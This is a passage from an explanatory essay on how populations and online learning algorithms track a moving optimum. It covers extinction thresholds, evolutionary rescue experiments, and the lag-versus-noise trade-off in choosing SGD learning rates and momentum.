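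Larger populations help only slowly, because the benefit depends on ln K. The move load can drive the population extinct before the optimal trait is lost only if σ ln K is at least about 1. When σ = 0.05, this requires nearly 500 million individuals.

When Hall and colleagues took z from their simulations, the formula predicted population size almost perfectly. Predicting z itself is harder because it depends on a few individuals at the leading edge, and Hall and colleagues' estimate of z contains a constant they could not determine. The effect also requires frequent, small mutations. If mutations are rarer and larger, an individual from the middle of the population can have offspring beyond the leading edge, and a lucky lineage can return to the optimum in a few jumps.

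Sexual populations in the same simulations did not collapse in this way. Sex recombines genes from the bulk of the population in each generation, so the population's future does not depend on a few leading individuals. However, in these simulations an unlimited number of genes affected the trait. Hall and colleagues note that when Bürger and Lynch simulated a limited number of genes in 1995, chance changes in genetic variance drove sexual populations extinct sooner, and under slower environmental change, than the deterministic theory predicts.

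### The race after a sudden shift

Even in the standard model, a population can die out after a single large jump in the optimum. Its mean fitness rises as the lag closes, but at first the average individual leaves fewer than one surviving offspring, so the population shrinks until the lag is back below the critical value L_c. Gomulkiewicz and Holt analysed this process in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995) and introduced the term "evolutionary rescue" for cases where the population adapts in time to survive.

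The model follows two quantities, the population size N and the lag L:

N(t+1) = W̄(t)·N(t) and L(t+1) = (1 − s)L(t).

These equations never produce extinction, because N never reaches zero and W̄ eventually rises above 1. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore chose a critical population size below which chance events, such as a generation with few females, would probably drive the population extinct. Rescue means that N starts to rise before it gets that low.

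For the example population with its original parabola, the outcome depends sharply on the size of the jump. The population starts with 1,000 individuals and has a critical lag of 2.9 standard deviations.

| Lag after the jump | First growth rate | Generations of decline | Lowest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.18 | 14 | 309 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 23 | 21 |
| 6 | −0.66 | 31 | below 1 |

A larger jump makes each generation's losses heavier and also makes the decline last longer. Adding up the losses gives approximately

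ln(N_start/N_lowest) ≈ (r_max/2s)(a − 1 − ln a),

where a is the initial lag load divided by r_max. Initial maladaptation enters through a, and genetic variance enters mainly through s. Halving the genetic variance roughly halves s, which doubles the total decline on the log scale. After a jump to a lag of 4, the lowest number would then be about 100 instead of 309.

A larger starting population can survive a larger jump, but the benefit depends only on the logarithm of its size. To have 50 individuals left after a jump to a lag of 6, the population would need to start with about 140,000. Barfield and Holt (2016), in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, found the same pattern in simulations of every individual and its genes. Raising the maximum number of breeding adults from 64 to 256 increased the jump a population could survive about as much as raising it from 256 to 1,024.

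They also tested how much the outcome depends on the genes present when the environment changes. They let 100 populations evolve under identical conditions, stored the genes of each, and then ran each one through the same sudden change 100 times. Populations survived in 44% of all runs, but survival ranged from 3% for one starting population to 98% for another. Differences in genetic variance accounted for 53% of this variation, and differences in the mean genetic value for 20%. Most extinctions came soon after the change. Measuring genetic variance before the change would therefore improve a forecast considerably, though populations with similar variance can have quite different prospects.

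### Shrinking numbers and lost variation

The equations for the race keep s constant, so they leave out a feedback in which a shrinking population loses genetic variance, responds more slowly and shrinks further. Conservation biologists call this kind of feedback an extinction vortex. Small populations lose variance because some gene variants disappear by chance when their carriers leave no offspring. Under a steady trend, this loss also lowers the critical rate, so a population reduced by a few bad years may be unable to follow a trend it easily followed before.

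Barfield and Holt added this loop to the equations for the race by making heritability, the heritable share of the trait's variance, depend on population size. Heritability was at most 0.5 and fell to half of that at 60 individuals. A population that started with 1,000 individuals shrank severely and then recovered, but one that started with 700 died out, although every other value was the same. The smaller population's mean fitness rose in every generation, but by less and less, and never reached one surviving offspring per individual.

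Barfield and Holt present this as an illustration and say that real genetic variance is unlikely to follow population size so closely. In their detailed simulations, heritability sometimes rose while the population was adapting. Chance removes only about 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variance per generation, where N_e is the effective population size. Over twenty generations, the loss is about 2% at an effective size of 500 and about 18% at 50. A brief decline in a large population therefore does little genetic harm. The vortex becomes dangerous when the population is very small or stays small for a long time.

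In *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, populations whose growth slowed with crowding declined faster, reached lower numbers and stayed there longer than populations without this effect. Large populations, which earlier theory had considered fairly safe, suffered most. Losing genetic variance reduced growth only in the populations affected by crowding. It increased growth in the others, perhaps because fewer individuals were far from the mean, which lowered the standing load (the average fitness lost to such variation).

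Crowding does not always work against rescue. Chevin and Bridle explain that as a poorly adapted majority declines, it leaves more food and space for a rare mutant that tolerates the new conditions, so the mutant is less likely to die out by chance. This matters most for microbes, whose huge populations often produce such mutants. Even in microbes, new mutations decide the outcome only within a narrow range of stress. The population survives without them if the stress is lower, and they rarely help enough if it is higher.

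### The same change, slow or fast

The example population dies out if its optimum jumps by 6 standard deviations at once. If the optimum moves the same distance over 200 generations, k is 0.03, the lag stays below 1.26 and the population keeps growing. Even after the sudden jump, the population could live in the new conditions if it had time to adapt. Mathematicians call such a collapse rate-induced tipping because it depends on how fast conditions change.

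A population can tip in this way without any evolution. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (Barker, Fleurantin and colleagues, 2026) models a species that lives along a line and spreads by random movement. Its habitat, a stretch about 25 units long, moves from one fixed position to another, speeding up at first and slowing down at the end. The species has an Allee effect, meaning that below a certain density it declines even in good habitat, for instance because individuals fail to find mates.

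When the habitat moves slowly, individuals at its front edge settle new ground while those at the rear die, and the population follows a little behind. When it moves fast, most individuals are left on ground that can no longer support them. Too few reach the new habitat to exceed the Allee threshold, so they decline there too. For a displacement of 31.3 units, Barker and colleagues calculated a critical rate of about 0.967. The population survived at 0.957 and died out at 0.977.

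Displacements below about 30 units did not cause extinction at any speed, because enough of the population was always within reach of the new habitat. Similarly, in the evolving population, even a sudden change of less than 2.9 standard deviations, the critical lag, leaves mean fitness above replacement. Beyond these distances, slowing the change can save the population even if the total change stays the same.

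Barker and colleagues proved that a population with an Allee effect survives any move that is slow enough, but dies out if the move is fast and far enough. They found a single critical rate between these outcomes only by computation, in one specific model. They say that in other models the outcome might switch between survival and extinction more than once as the rate rises.

Evolution can also raise the threshold of environmental stress above which a population collapses. In the model of *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, this threshold depends on the population's mean trait and rises as the trait evolves. When genetic variance is high, the threshold rises fast enough to stay above the actual stress, which prevents collapse. This protection weakens as the maximum stress increases.

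### Why warning signs can be missing

Ecologists often look for critical slowing down as a sign that a population is approaching collapse. As conditions bring the population closer to a threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its numbers fluctuate more widely and each count resembles the previous one more closely. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, stress that this reasoning applies only when conditions change slowly compared with the population's own dynamics.

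Rate-induced tipping does not meet that condition. Throughout the habitat's move, a full population living at the habitat's current position would remain stable and recover from a disturbance as quickly as ever. The actual population dies out because it is too far from that state. A sudden shift of the optimum comes with even less warning, since the population is well adapted until the shift happens.

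Recovery from disturbances does slow near an evolutionary tipping point, but the slowing occurs in the lag, which is difficult to observe. In the example where fitness levels off, a small disturbance of the lag takes about 42 generations to shrink to roughly a third if the optimum stands still, about 80 at k = 0.03, and 190 at k = 0.035, close to the tipping point at 0.036. To detect this change, a biologist would have to measure the distance between the mean trait and the optimum over many generations. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and a trend requires a series of such estimates. Counting individuals would not help much, because at k = 0.035 the population still grows by 0.11 per generation. Osmond and Klausmeier likewise conclude that generic warning signs have little power to detect imminent extinction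 and require data that are hard to gather.

In an asexual population, the event to watch for is the loss of perhaps one individual in 10,000, which an ordinary sample would miss. Hall and colleagues expect chance events among the few fittest individuals to cause large swings in the size of the whole population. But such swings are ambiguous evidence, because more erratic weather also increases them, even when no threshold is near. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also report that in some models with an Allee effect, fluctuations become smaller before a collapse.

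## What experiments and field studies of populations show

In theory, a population can survive a slow change that would kill it if sudden. Researchers can't control how fast the climate changes, so the direct tests come from laboratories. In a lab, bacteria reproduce within minutes or hours, and experimenters can raise an antibiotic dose at any speed.

### The same dose at different speeds

In 2013, Haley Lindsey, Jenna Gallie, Susan Taylor and Benjamin Kerr published such a test on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the antibiotic rifampicin. They grew 1,255 populations, repeatedly moving bacteria into fresh medium. According to Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, every population began without the drug and was due to end at the same maximum concentration. One group received the maximum right after the first transfer, another reached it halfway through the experiment, and a third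 reached it only at the end.

Gallie reports in *Effects of rapid environmental change on evolution* that fewer populations survived when the dose rose faster. But the populations whose dose rose fastest also spent almost the whole experiment at the maximum dose, while those whose dose rose slowest spent hardly any time there and so had less time to die out at that dose. The survival rates alone can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of time at the maximum dose. The genetic results are better evidence that speed itself matters.

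*E. coli* usually becomes resistant to rifampicin through mutations in a single gene, *rpoB*. Survivors of the two slower treatments had a wider variety of these mutations, and some had several at once. *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (University of Washington, 2013) describes how the team used genetic engineering to test the effect of each mutation on its own. Some mutations helped at low doses but could not save a population at the full dose. Bacteria with one of these mutations could later gain a second, and the two together protected them at the full dose. When a population meets the full dose immediately, the first of these mutations doesn't help it, so it survives only if a single mutation is enough.

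In these bacteria, the speed of environmental change also determined which genotypes a population could reach. Kerr suggests that traces of antibiotics in farm and industrial waste may prepare bacteria in the same way to resist high doses. The moving-optimum model leaves out this effect of speed because its trait can always pass through every value on the way to the optimum.

*Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity* gives an idea of the size of the effect. Five populations of bacteria started at the lowest concentration of the antibiotic cefotaxime that normally stops growth, and three died before the dose reached four times that level. All 19 populations that started at weaker doses survived. Because five is a small sample, the researchers put another 20 populations through the same schedule, and five died, a rate of 25% compared with 60%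 in the first batch. Across both batches, eight of 25 populations died, and the difference from the 19 that all survived is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065).

In *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, bacteria died out when the antibiotic dose rose by 50% or 100% at each step. Their cultures often became thinner first, which gave some warning of extinction. A thin culture also passed fewer cells, and so less genetic variation, to the next dose, as in an extinction vortex.

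Such experiments can show that the speed of environmental change affects survival, because the experimenter controls that speed. They can't provide a critical rate for birds or trees. Gallie puts microbial populations in this kind of work at around ten billion, whereas larger organisms have far smaller populations and have to rely mostly on the variation they already have.

### One seed mix in thirty climates

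*Rapid adaptation and extinction in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis* (Wu, Bellagio and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the GrENE-net research network tested how well plants can adapt outdoors from existing genetic variation. The network mixed equal shares of seed from 231 lines of thale cress from across the species' native range. In autumn 2017, it began sowing the mixture at sites from Germany to the Negev desert and the United States. Each site had 12 trays, with about 15,000 seeds sown in each. Nobody watered, fertilized or sheltered the plants. The researchers counted them for up to five years and sequenced the DNA of about 70,000 survivors from the first three years.

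Most of the seeds were sown in a climate unlike their own, so each tray tested a sudden shift of the optimum rather than a steady trend. Of the 43 original sites, seven failed for practical reasons, and six lost all their plants within a few months, possibly because of the extreme climate. At the other 30, the plants reproduced for at least one generation. The number of trays with more than one flower to sequence fell from 319 in the first year to 217 in the second and 182 in the third. These counts are only a rough guide to survival because they exclude trays in which the researchers sampled a single flower.

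In 24 of the 30 gardens, the genetic changes in separate trays were clearly correlated. This points to selection, because chance can make a gene variant more common in one tray but is unlikely to favour the same variants in 12 trays at once. Gardens with similar climates also had similar genetic changes. The correlation was about 0.45 among three warm gardens in southern Spain, whereas the changes in Konstanz (Germany) and Madrid tended to go in opposite directions (−0.39). In Madrid, lines known to flower early became more common.

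Selection on individual variants could be very strong. One variant of *CAM5*, a gene that becomes more active in heat, had an estimated fitness advantage of 57% in Cádiz and a disadvantage of 47% in Brixen im Thale, in Austria. Part of this effect may come from other genes in the same lines, because the plants mostly fertilize themselves and sets of gene variants therefore become more or less common together.

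In eight gardens, populations shrank and then recovered, or at least grew between the second and third generations, as they should under evolutionary rescue. Carlson, Cunningham and Westley (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue in a changing world*, listed several possible cases in nature but concluded that compelling evidence "remains elusive". GrENE-net comes closer to such evidence because it recorded population size and genetic change together. However, all the trays in a garden share the same weather, so a good year could make them all recover without evolution. Sowing the original mix again beside the evolved populations would show how much of the recovery came from evolution.

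### What separated survivors from extinct populations

In the warm gardens, populations whose genetic change was hard to predict in the first year tended to die out in the following years. Wu and colleagues measured predictability by training a model on all the gardens but one and using it to predict which lines would become more common in the garden left out. The model used the links between gene variants and climate, along with each line's tolerance of unfamiliar temperatures. Its predictions explained between 0 and 29% of the variation in a tray's results. At an annual mean temperature of about 15 °C, a population had a better than even chance of survival only if the predictions explained more than 15% of this variation. Predictability dropped in gardens warmer than about 18 °C.

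Predictability was also low in cold, wet gardens, but few plants died there, presumably because selection was weak. Erratic change therefore doesn't always mean that a population is in danger. The University of Würzburg's *How plants around the world are responding to climate change* (2026) quotes the project's leader, Moises Exposito-Alonso, who argues that a population can't keep up its numbers for five years unless fitter genotypes take over, but limits this conclusion to warm environments.

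The cause of the extinctions is less clear. Wu and colleagues compare the pattern to an evolutionary tipping point, beyond which selection kills plants faster than the population can adapt. But a tray with few survivors would look erratic anyway, because chance has more influence in a small population and a handful of flowers gives a poor estimate of the population's genes. Low predictability may therefore be partly a result of near-extinction rather than its cause.

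The experiment probably also overstates what a natural population could do. Each tray contained lines from the species' whole range, including plants already suited to hot climates. A local population would have far fewer of the variants it needed. The survivors show that selection among existing variants can work within a few years if the right variants are present.

### Measuring a lag without seeing the optimum

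In a wild population, biologists can record the trait and the climate, but they rarely observe the optimum. Suppose a bird population lays its eggs three days earlier each decade. If the best date also moves three days earlier, the population is keeping pace, but if it moves five days earlier, the population falls two days further behind each decade. The recorded laying dates would be the same in both cases. A population that keeps pace may also be consistently late, whether by one day or by ten.

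Selection provides indirect evidence of adaptation lag. If early birds raise more young than late ones year after year, the average bird is presumably laying too late. For *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, Viktoriia Radchuk's team searched 10,090 abstracts for records of this kind and found 58 publications with usable data, covering 1,413 species. Only 17 of these species, in 13 countries, had yearly measurements of selection as well as of climate and traits. These 17 species supplied 71 "studies", but the team counted each combination of species, place, climate variable, trait and measure of fitness as a separate study, so 71 is not the number of populations.

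Temperatures in these studies rose by an average of 0.04 °C a year, and events such as egg laying came earlier when it was warmer. Earlier individuals also had higher fitness, and a delay of one standard deviation lowered fitness by about 16% of the average. In roughly two thirds of 38 studies of timing, the trait was shifting in the direction selection favoured, though this share was not clearly more than half (p = 0.07). Body size and mass showed no consistent response.

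To turn selection into a lag, Radchuk's team rearranged the formula for the selection gradient, β:

L = β(ω² + σ_p²),

They set the trait's variance, σ_p², to 1 and compared the resulting lag with the critical lag. They had no measurements of ω², the squared width of the fitness curve, for their own species, so for each study they drew 1,000 values from a distribution published for other species. With large values of ω², the lag exceeded the critical lag in 9 of 13 species. The probability that none of the species was at risk was practically zero.

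The borrowed width matters a great deal. The table uses the average strength of selection, β = 0.159, and keeps r_max at 0.2 as in the earlier examples.

| Squared width of the fitness curve, ω² | Inferred lag | Critical lag | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 3.34 | 2.90 | −0.07 |
| 40 | 6.52 | 4.05 | −0.32 |

For the same measured strength of selection, a broader fitness curve implies a larger lag, so the population is safe if ω², which measures the curve's width, is below about 15 and shrinking if it is above. If fitness levels off far from the optimum, knowing the width is not enough to determine the lag, because two different lags can produce the same strength of selection.

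A second difficulty is that the records are short. Radchuk's team found no trend in the strength of selection over time and took this as a sign that the lag had settled, as the moving-optimum model predicts. But the median record covered 29 years, perhaps ten generations for many birds, while a new lag in the example population with a response rate of 0.024 takes about 42 generations to reach 63% of its final size. Unless flexible behaviour speeds up the response, selection should have been getting stronger during these records, although a weak trend might be hard to detect.

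A bias unrelated to climate could also produce steady selection. For instance, well-fed birds may both lay earlier and raise more chicks, so early layers would have higher fitness even if the average laying date were already the best one. The team lists this kind of correlation among its caveats, along with incomplete measures of fitness.

### A sample of common birds

Of the 71 studies with selection data, 95% were of birds and only one was of a mammal. None covered insects or amphibians, although arthropods accounted for 88% of the larger collection without selection data. Most records came from the Northern Hemisphere, and many were of common species such as great tits and magpies. Radchuk's team acknowledges these limits and expects the outlook for rare species to be worse. The sample would also miss the populations that went extinct fastest, because a population has to persist for years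 to supply a long record.

The title's "most likely insufficient" is stronger than the analysis of extinction risk supports. In the text, the team calls the probability that most of its study populations are at risk "low but non-negligible". The evidence for imperfect timing is firmer than the evidence for imminent decline, because only the evidence for decline depends on the borrowed widths.

A forecast also requires an estimate of how fast the optimum moves. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, include this in a formula for the fastest warming that a bird population can follow:

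η_c = ½ √(2r_max γ/T) · G/|B|.

Here η_c is the critical rate of warming in °C per year, γ the strength of selection around the optimum, T the generation time and G the genetic variance of laying date. B is how far the best laying date shifts per degree, so doubling it halves the critical rate. The factor ½ appears because selection on laying date acts only on females.

Murray and colleagues collected published values of growth, generation time and genetic variance for three species. If γ and B were the same in all three, song sparrows could follow warming about 13 times as fast as common gulls, and great tits almost four times as fast as the gulls. These ratios are only illustrative, because γ and B probably differ between species and the song sparrow's growth rate comes from the rock sparrow. The formula also leaves out males, which can influence when their mates lay, for example by feeding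 them during courtship. Murray and colleagues found that genes acting through males can speed up or slow down the response, so a forecast rate based on females alone may be too high or too low.

### Transplants and trees

Researchers can locate an optimum more directly by growing the same population in many climates. GrENE-net made this possible for its 231 founder lines. Among the lines with the narrowest tolerance, which showed the clearest adaptation to their home climate, the estimated optimum averaged 1.87 °C colder than the home climate is now. Leventhal and Exposito-Alonso's pooled field trials gave almost the same figure, 1.91 °C, but the two projects are not fully independent because they share a species and some researchers.

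This estimate may be biased. Wu and colleagues approximated each line's optimum by averaging the temperatures of the gardens, giving more weight to those where the line became common. Such an average tends to fall towards the middle of the gardens' range, so lines from the hottest places could appear to be adapted to cooler ones even if they had no lag. Seed that has spent years in a collection has also stopped evolving, which would widen the gap between its optimum and the current climate at its home site.

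Trees are likely to lag far behind a changing climate. If a generation takes 50 years and the climate warms by 0.04 °C a year, even a population with a response rate of 1, the highest possible, would trail by 2 °C. *Assessing Future Maladaptation Risk in the Keystone Species Populus tremuloides*, a study of the North American aspen, describes tree populations as better adapted to the climate in which they became established, sometimes centuries ago, than to the present one.

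*Range margin populations show high climate adaptation lags in European trees* measured adaptation lag in six forest tree species, using data from 706 populations in 97 common gardens, plantations where trees from different places grow side by side. The researchers modelled how tall each population would grow in different climates, then calculated its lag as the difference between the climate that maximized its height and the climate at its place of origin. Lags were high in populations from the edges of a species' range.

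However, height is an imperfect measure of fitness. A tree may grow fastest in a mild climate where an occasional late frost would kill it, and trees from the cold edge of a range may grow taller with extra warmth regardless of their history. If the models pull estimates towards the middle of the gardens' range, they would also exaggerate the lag, most of all at the edges. The gardens can show that a population grows better in another climate, but recent warming is only one possible reason.

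A reciprocal transplant, in which researchers plant each population at its own site and at the others', helps separate the explanations. *Variation among populations of Quercus macrocarpa in a reciprocal transplant experiment* applies the method to bur oaks along a gradient of latitude. If every population grows best at the northern site, that site may have better soil, but if southern trees outperform the local trees there, a more likely explanation is that warming has moved the optimum past the local population. The comparison still substitutes distance for time, and northern and southern sites differ in day length and pests as well as temperature.

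The result matters to foresters because a planted tree may stand for a century. The aspen study argues that the lag undermines the usual preference for local seed and supports assisted migration, in which foresters plant seed from populations that already live in the climate expected at the planting site. But seedlings still have to survive today's frosts, so trees from the seed best suited to the later climate may do poorly in their first winters.

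## How fast a learner should update: lag against noise

An engineer can choose a learner's response rate. Within the range that works, a higher rate reduces the lag of k/s behind a steady trend, but it also makes the learner more sensitive to noise. A learner never observes the optimum directly. A spam filter, for example, learns from individual emails, and one email is weak evidence of what spam in general looks like this week. If the filter takes large steps, it mostly follows the quirks of the last few emails.

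Suppose the simple tracker observes the optimum plus a random error of variance σ². Its state is then a weighted average of past observations, and the random error in that average has variance σ²s/(2 − s). With s = 1, the tracker copies the latest observation, including its error. With s = 0.1, averaging reduces the variance to σ²/19, but the tracker trails a steady trend by ten steps. The tracker can reduce noise only by relying more on old observations, which reflect where the optimum used to be.

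### A bound with three terms

In stochastic gradient descent, each update uses the gradient from one example or a small batch, which equals the true gradient plus noise of variance σ². Cutler and colleagues assumed that the error surface is a bowl with curvature of at least μ in every direction. If the root-mean-square movement of the optimum is at most Δ per update, the tracking error (the expected squared distance from the optimum) satisfies

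E‖x_t − θ_t‖² ≲ (1 − μη)^t ‖x_0 − θ_0‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)².

The sign ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The first term comes from the starting point and fades with time, but the other two remain however long the learner trains. As the learning rate increases, the noise term, ησ²/μ, grows and the lag term, (Δ/μη)², shrinks.

With μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, they take these values:

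| Learning rate, η | Noise term | Lag term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.301 |

To find the best rate, set the derivative of the sum with respect to η to zero:

σ²/μ − 2Δ²/(μ²η³) = 0, so η = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3).

This is the cube-root rule. At the best rate, the lag term is exactly half the noise term. For Δ = 0.01, the rule gives a best rate of η ≈ 0.058 and a remaining error (the sum of the two terms) of about 0.088. For Δ = 0.1, it gives about 0.27 and 0.41. Drift ten times as fast therefore raises both by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6.

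These figures are bounds up to constant factors, not predictions. For a single parameter and a steady trend, the tracking error can be calculated exactly, and its noise term is about half as large as in the bound. With Δ = 0.01, the best rate is about 0.074, which gives an error of 0.057. The rule's rate of 0.058 gives an error of 0.059, so the rule works well here even though its constant is off.

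Setting the learning rate too low raises the error more than setting it too high by the same factor. According to the bound, half the best rate raises the error by 67%, and twice the best rate raises it by 42%. A rate ten times too low makes the error 33 times the minimum, compared with less than seven times for a rate ten times too high. An engineer who is unsure how fast a trend is moving should therefore lean towards the higher rate.

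The bowl's curvature in its steepest direction, μ_max, also limits the rate. The bound holds only for η up to 1/(2μ_max), because larger steps can overshoot in that direction. If μ = 1 and μ_max = 10, the limit is 0.05. For Δ = 0.1 the sum is then 4.05 instead of 0.41, and almost all of it is lag along the shallow directions. In this case, which Cutler and colleagues call the high drift-to-noise regime, the learner should take the largest step within this limit, and less noisy data would hardly help.

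The bound describes an average over many runs, but a deployed learner gets only one. Cutler and colleagues also proved a version for single runs, assuming that extreme noise and extreme movements are rare. With probability 1 − δ, the squared distance is at most a constant times ln(e/δ) times the sum of the noise and lag terms, once the effect of the starting point has faded. For δ = 1%, the logarithm is about 5.6.

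### Why the learning rate must not decay to zero

When the optimum is fixed, the standard advice is to shrink the learning rate towards zero. With s = 1/t, for instance, the tracker's state is the plain average of all its observations, and the variance of its error, σ²/t, approaches zero over time.

The same average gives equal weight to every past position of the optimum, and after t steps those positions are about t/2 steps old on average. If the optimum moves by k per step, the average therefore lags it by about kt/2. For k = 0.01, the lag is about 5 after 1,000 steps and 50 after 10,000.

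Any other schedule that decays to zero also fails. If the lag stayed below some limit C, the learner's average correction per step would be at most ημC. Once η was small enough, this would be less than k/2, so the lag would grow by at least k/2 at every step and eventually pass C. Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*, describe decaying step sizes as turning adaptation off and recommend a small constant rate for learners that must track drift.

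Starting with large steps is still useful, provided the decay stops in time. In the schedule that Cutler and colleagues propose, the learning rate starts at the highest permitted value and repeatedly moves halfway towards the cube-root value. For a single parameter with μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01 that starts 10 units behind the optimum, a learner with a constant rate of 0.058 needs nearly 100 steps to bring the tracking error down to 0.07, while one using the schedule needs about 35.

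### Steady trends and random walks

The lag term contains 1/η² because it allows for movements that all go in the same direction. If the optimum instead takes a random walk, with each step as likely to go one way as the other, many of its movements cancel out. Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, showed that the lag term then grows only as 1/η. For one parameter and a small learning rate, the tracking error is about

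ησ²/(2μ) + Δ²/(2μη),

which is lowest at η = Δ/σ.

With μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the best rate for a random walk is 0.01, which gives an error of 0.01. On a steady trend of the same speed, that rate gives an error of about 1, roughly 18 times the minimum. Using the trend's best rate of 0.074 on a random walk gives an error of 0.039, about four times the minimum. The cube-root rule is therefore safer when the kind of drift is unknown.

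In simulations, Cutler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 20 parameters to 200 labels, one of which flipped at random at every step. The rate from the formula was close to the best rate in the simulation. But random flips resemble a random walk more than a trend, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule handles trends, which the lag term was designed for.

### What no learner can avoid

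A cleverer method than gradient descent might escape the trade-off. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proved that in one simple model it cannot do much better in the worst case. The target is a single number, the noise is Gaussian, and W is the sum of the target's squared movements over T steps. In units where μ = 1, a tracker with a well-chosen constant step has a total squared error of less than

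2(σ²T)^(2/3) W^(1/3).

No estimator can guarantee a total below 1/4096 of (σ²T)^(2/3) W^(1/3), even if it sees every observation before making its first estimate. Future observations help so little because they are as noisy as past ones, and the target may have moved just as far by then.

If the target moves by Δ at every step, then W = TΔ², and the error per step is proportional to (Δσ²)^(2/3), the same scaling as under the cube-root rule. The two constants differ by a factor of 8,192, so the theorem determines how the error grows with noise and drift but constrains its size only loosely. The theorem also applies only within a range of drift speeds. For 1,000 steps with μ = σ = 1, this is about 0.0001 to 0.18 per step, which includes both worked examples. It concerns the worst path the target could take, so a learner that knows the path will be a straight line can do better.

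Noise does more damage when successive errors resemble each other. A spam filter may receive many emails in a row from one advertising campaign, so averaging them reveals little about other spam. Khodadadian's bound multiplies the noise variance by τ = (1 + χ)/(1 − χ), where χ is the correlation between one error and the next. With χ = 0.5, τ is 3. For Δ = 0.01, the best rate then drops from 0.058 to 0.041, and the error bound rises from 0.088 to 0.18.

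Khodadadian proved that when drift is slow enough, even a learner that knows the correlations cannot avoid this increase, a factor of τ^(2/3). The increase stops growing once the correlations last much longer than the period over which the learner averages, because the errors are then nearly constant within that period and averaging removes almost none of them.

### Momentum

Engineers often add momentum to gradient descent. In the heavy-ball version, each step is a fraction β of the previous step plus a new gradient step. With β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has 35% of its original weight. If the optimum has moved since then, that gradient may point the wrong way.

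Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) extended the three-term bound to SGD with momentum in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*. With momentum coefficient β, the starting term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β)² and the noise term by a factor of 1/(1 − β). Their proof also requires a learning rate of at most μ(1 − β)²/(4μ_max²), so raising β from 0 to 0.9 lowers the permitted rate a hundredfold, and smaller steps lengthen the lag. Under a similar limit on the rate, they proved that some sequences of sudden shifts force a learner with momentum to stay misaligned for a minimum time after each shift. This "inertia window" grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β).

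Sahu and colleagues tested the theory on a bowl-shaped loss function with 100 parameters, whose optimum moved 0.01 per update. They measured the error after 5,000 updates, averaged over 20 runs. At a learning rate of 0.1 with β = 0.9 and the highest noise, the error was 40.7 for heavy-ball momentum and 21.4 for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position. Plain gradient descent had an error of 4.3. They found the same broad pattern in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, and they attribute it to lag caused by inertia.

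However, these comparisons give every method the same nominal learning rate. Yuan and colleagues had proved that when steps are small and β is not too close to 1, momentum behaves almost exactly like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/(1 − β). Their proof assumes a fixed optimum, but we can use the results of Sahu and colleagues to check whether the equivalence holds for a moving one.

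| Method | Learning rate | Effective rate, η/(1 − β) | Error, low noise | Error, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Plain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 2.02 |
| Plain | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 4.11 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.02 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 40.67 |

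The three methods with an effective rate of 0.10 have nearly the same error, with or without momentum. At high noise, a heavy-ball learner has the lowest error in the table, and its effective rate of 0.02 happens to be close to the best rate.

The large errors in the last row also come from noise, not lag. The error is almost eight times as large in the high-noise condition, which has eight times the noise variance of the low-noise one, whereas an error due to lag would be the same in both. On a steady trend, heavy-ball momentum shortens the lag to (1 − β)k/(μη), because the stored velocity carries the learner along with the optimum. Adding momentum without lowering the learning rate therefore has mostly the same effect as taking larger steps.

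The optimum in this test probably followed a nearly steady trend, although the paper describes a random walk. If the curvature is 1, as the noise figures imply, plain gradient descent at the lowest learning rate and low noise would have an error of about 1.05 under a steady trend of 0.01 per step. The measured error was 1.04, whereas a random walk would have produced an error of less than 0.1.

Momentum can still do harm just after a sudden shift, because the stored velocity can point towards the old optimum. Sahu and colleagues suggest resetting the velocity to zero when new gradients repeatedly conflict with it, but they have not analysed how well this works.

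Adam, the default optimizer for large neural networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, which shrinks where recent gradients have been large. Both parts depend on past gradients, which drift can make obsolete. In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) derived upper bounds that can favour Adam when noise dominates and plain gradient descent when drift dominates. Comparing upper bounds cannot prove which method is better, but their simulations of four learning problems showed the same pattern.

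### The Kalman filter

If the amounts of noise and drift are known, a learner can calculate its best step at every moment. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the standard method for this in 1960. A Kalman filter tracks both its estimate x and the variance P of that estimate's error.

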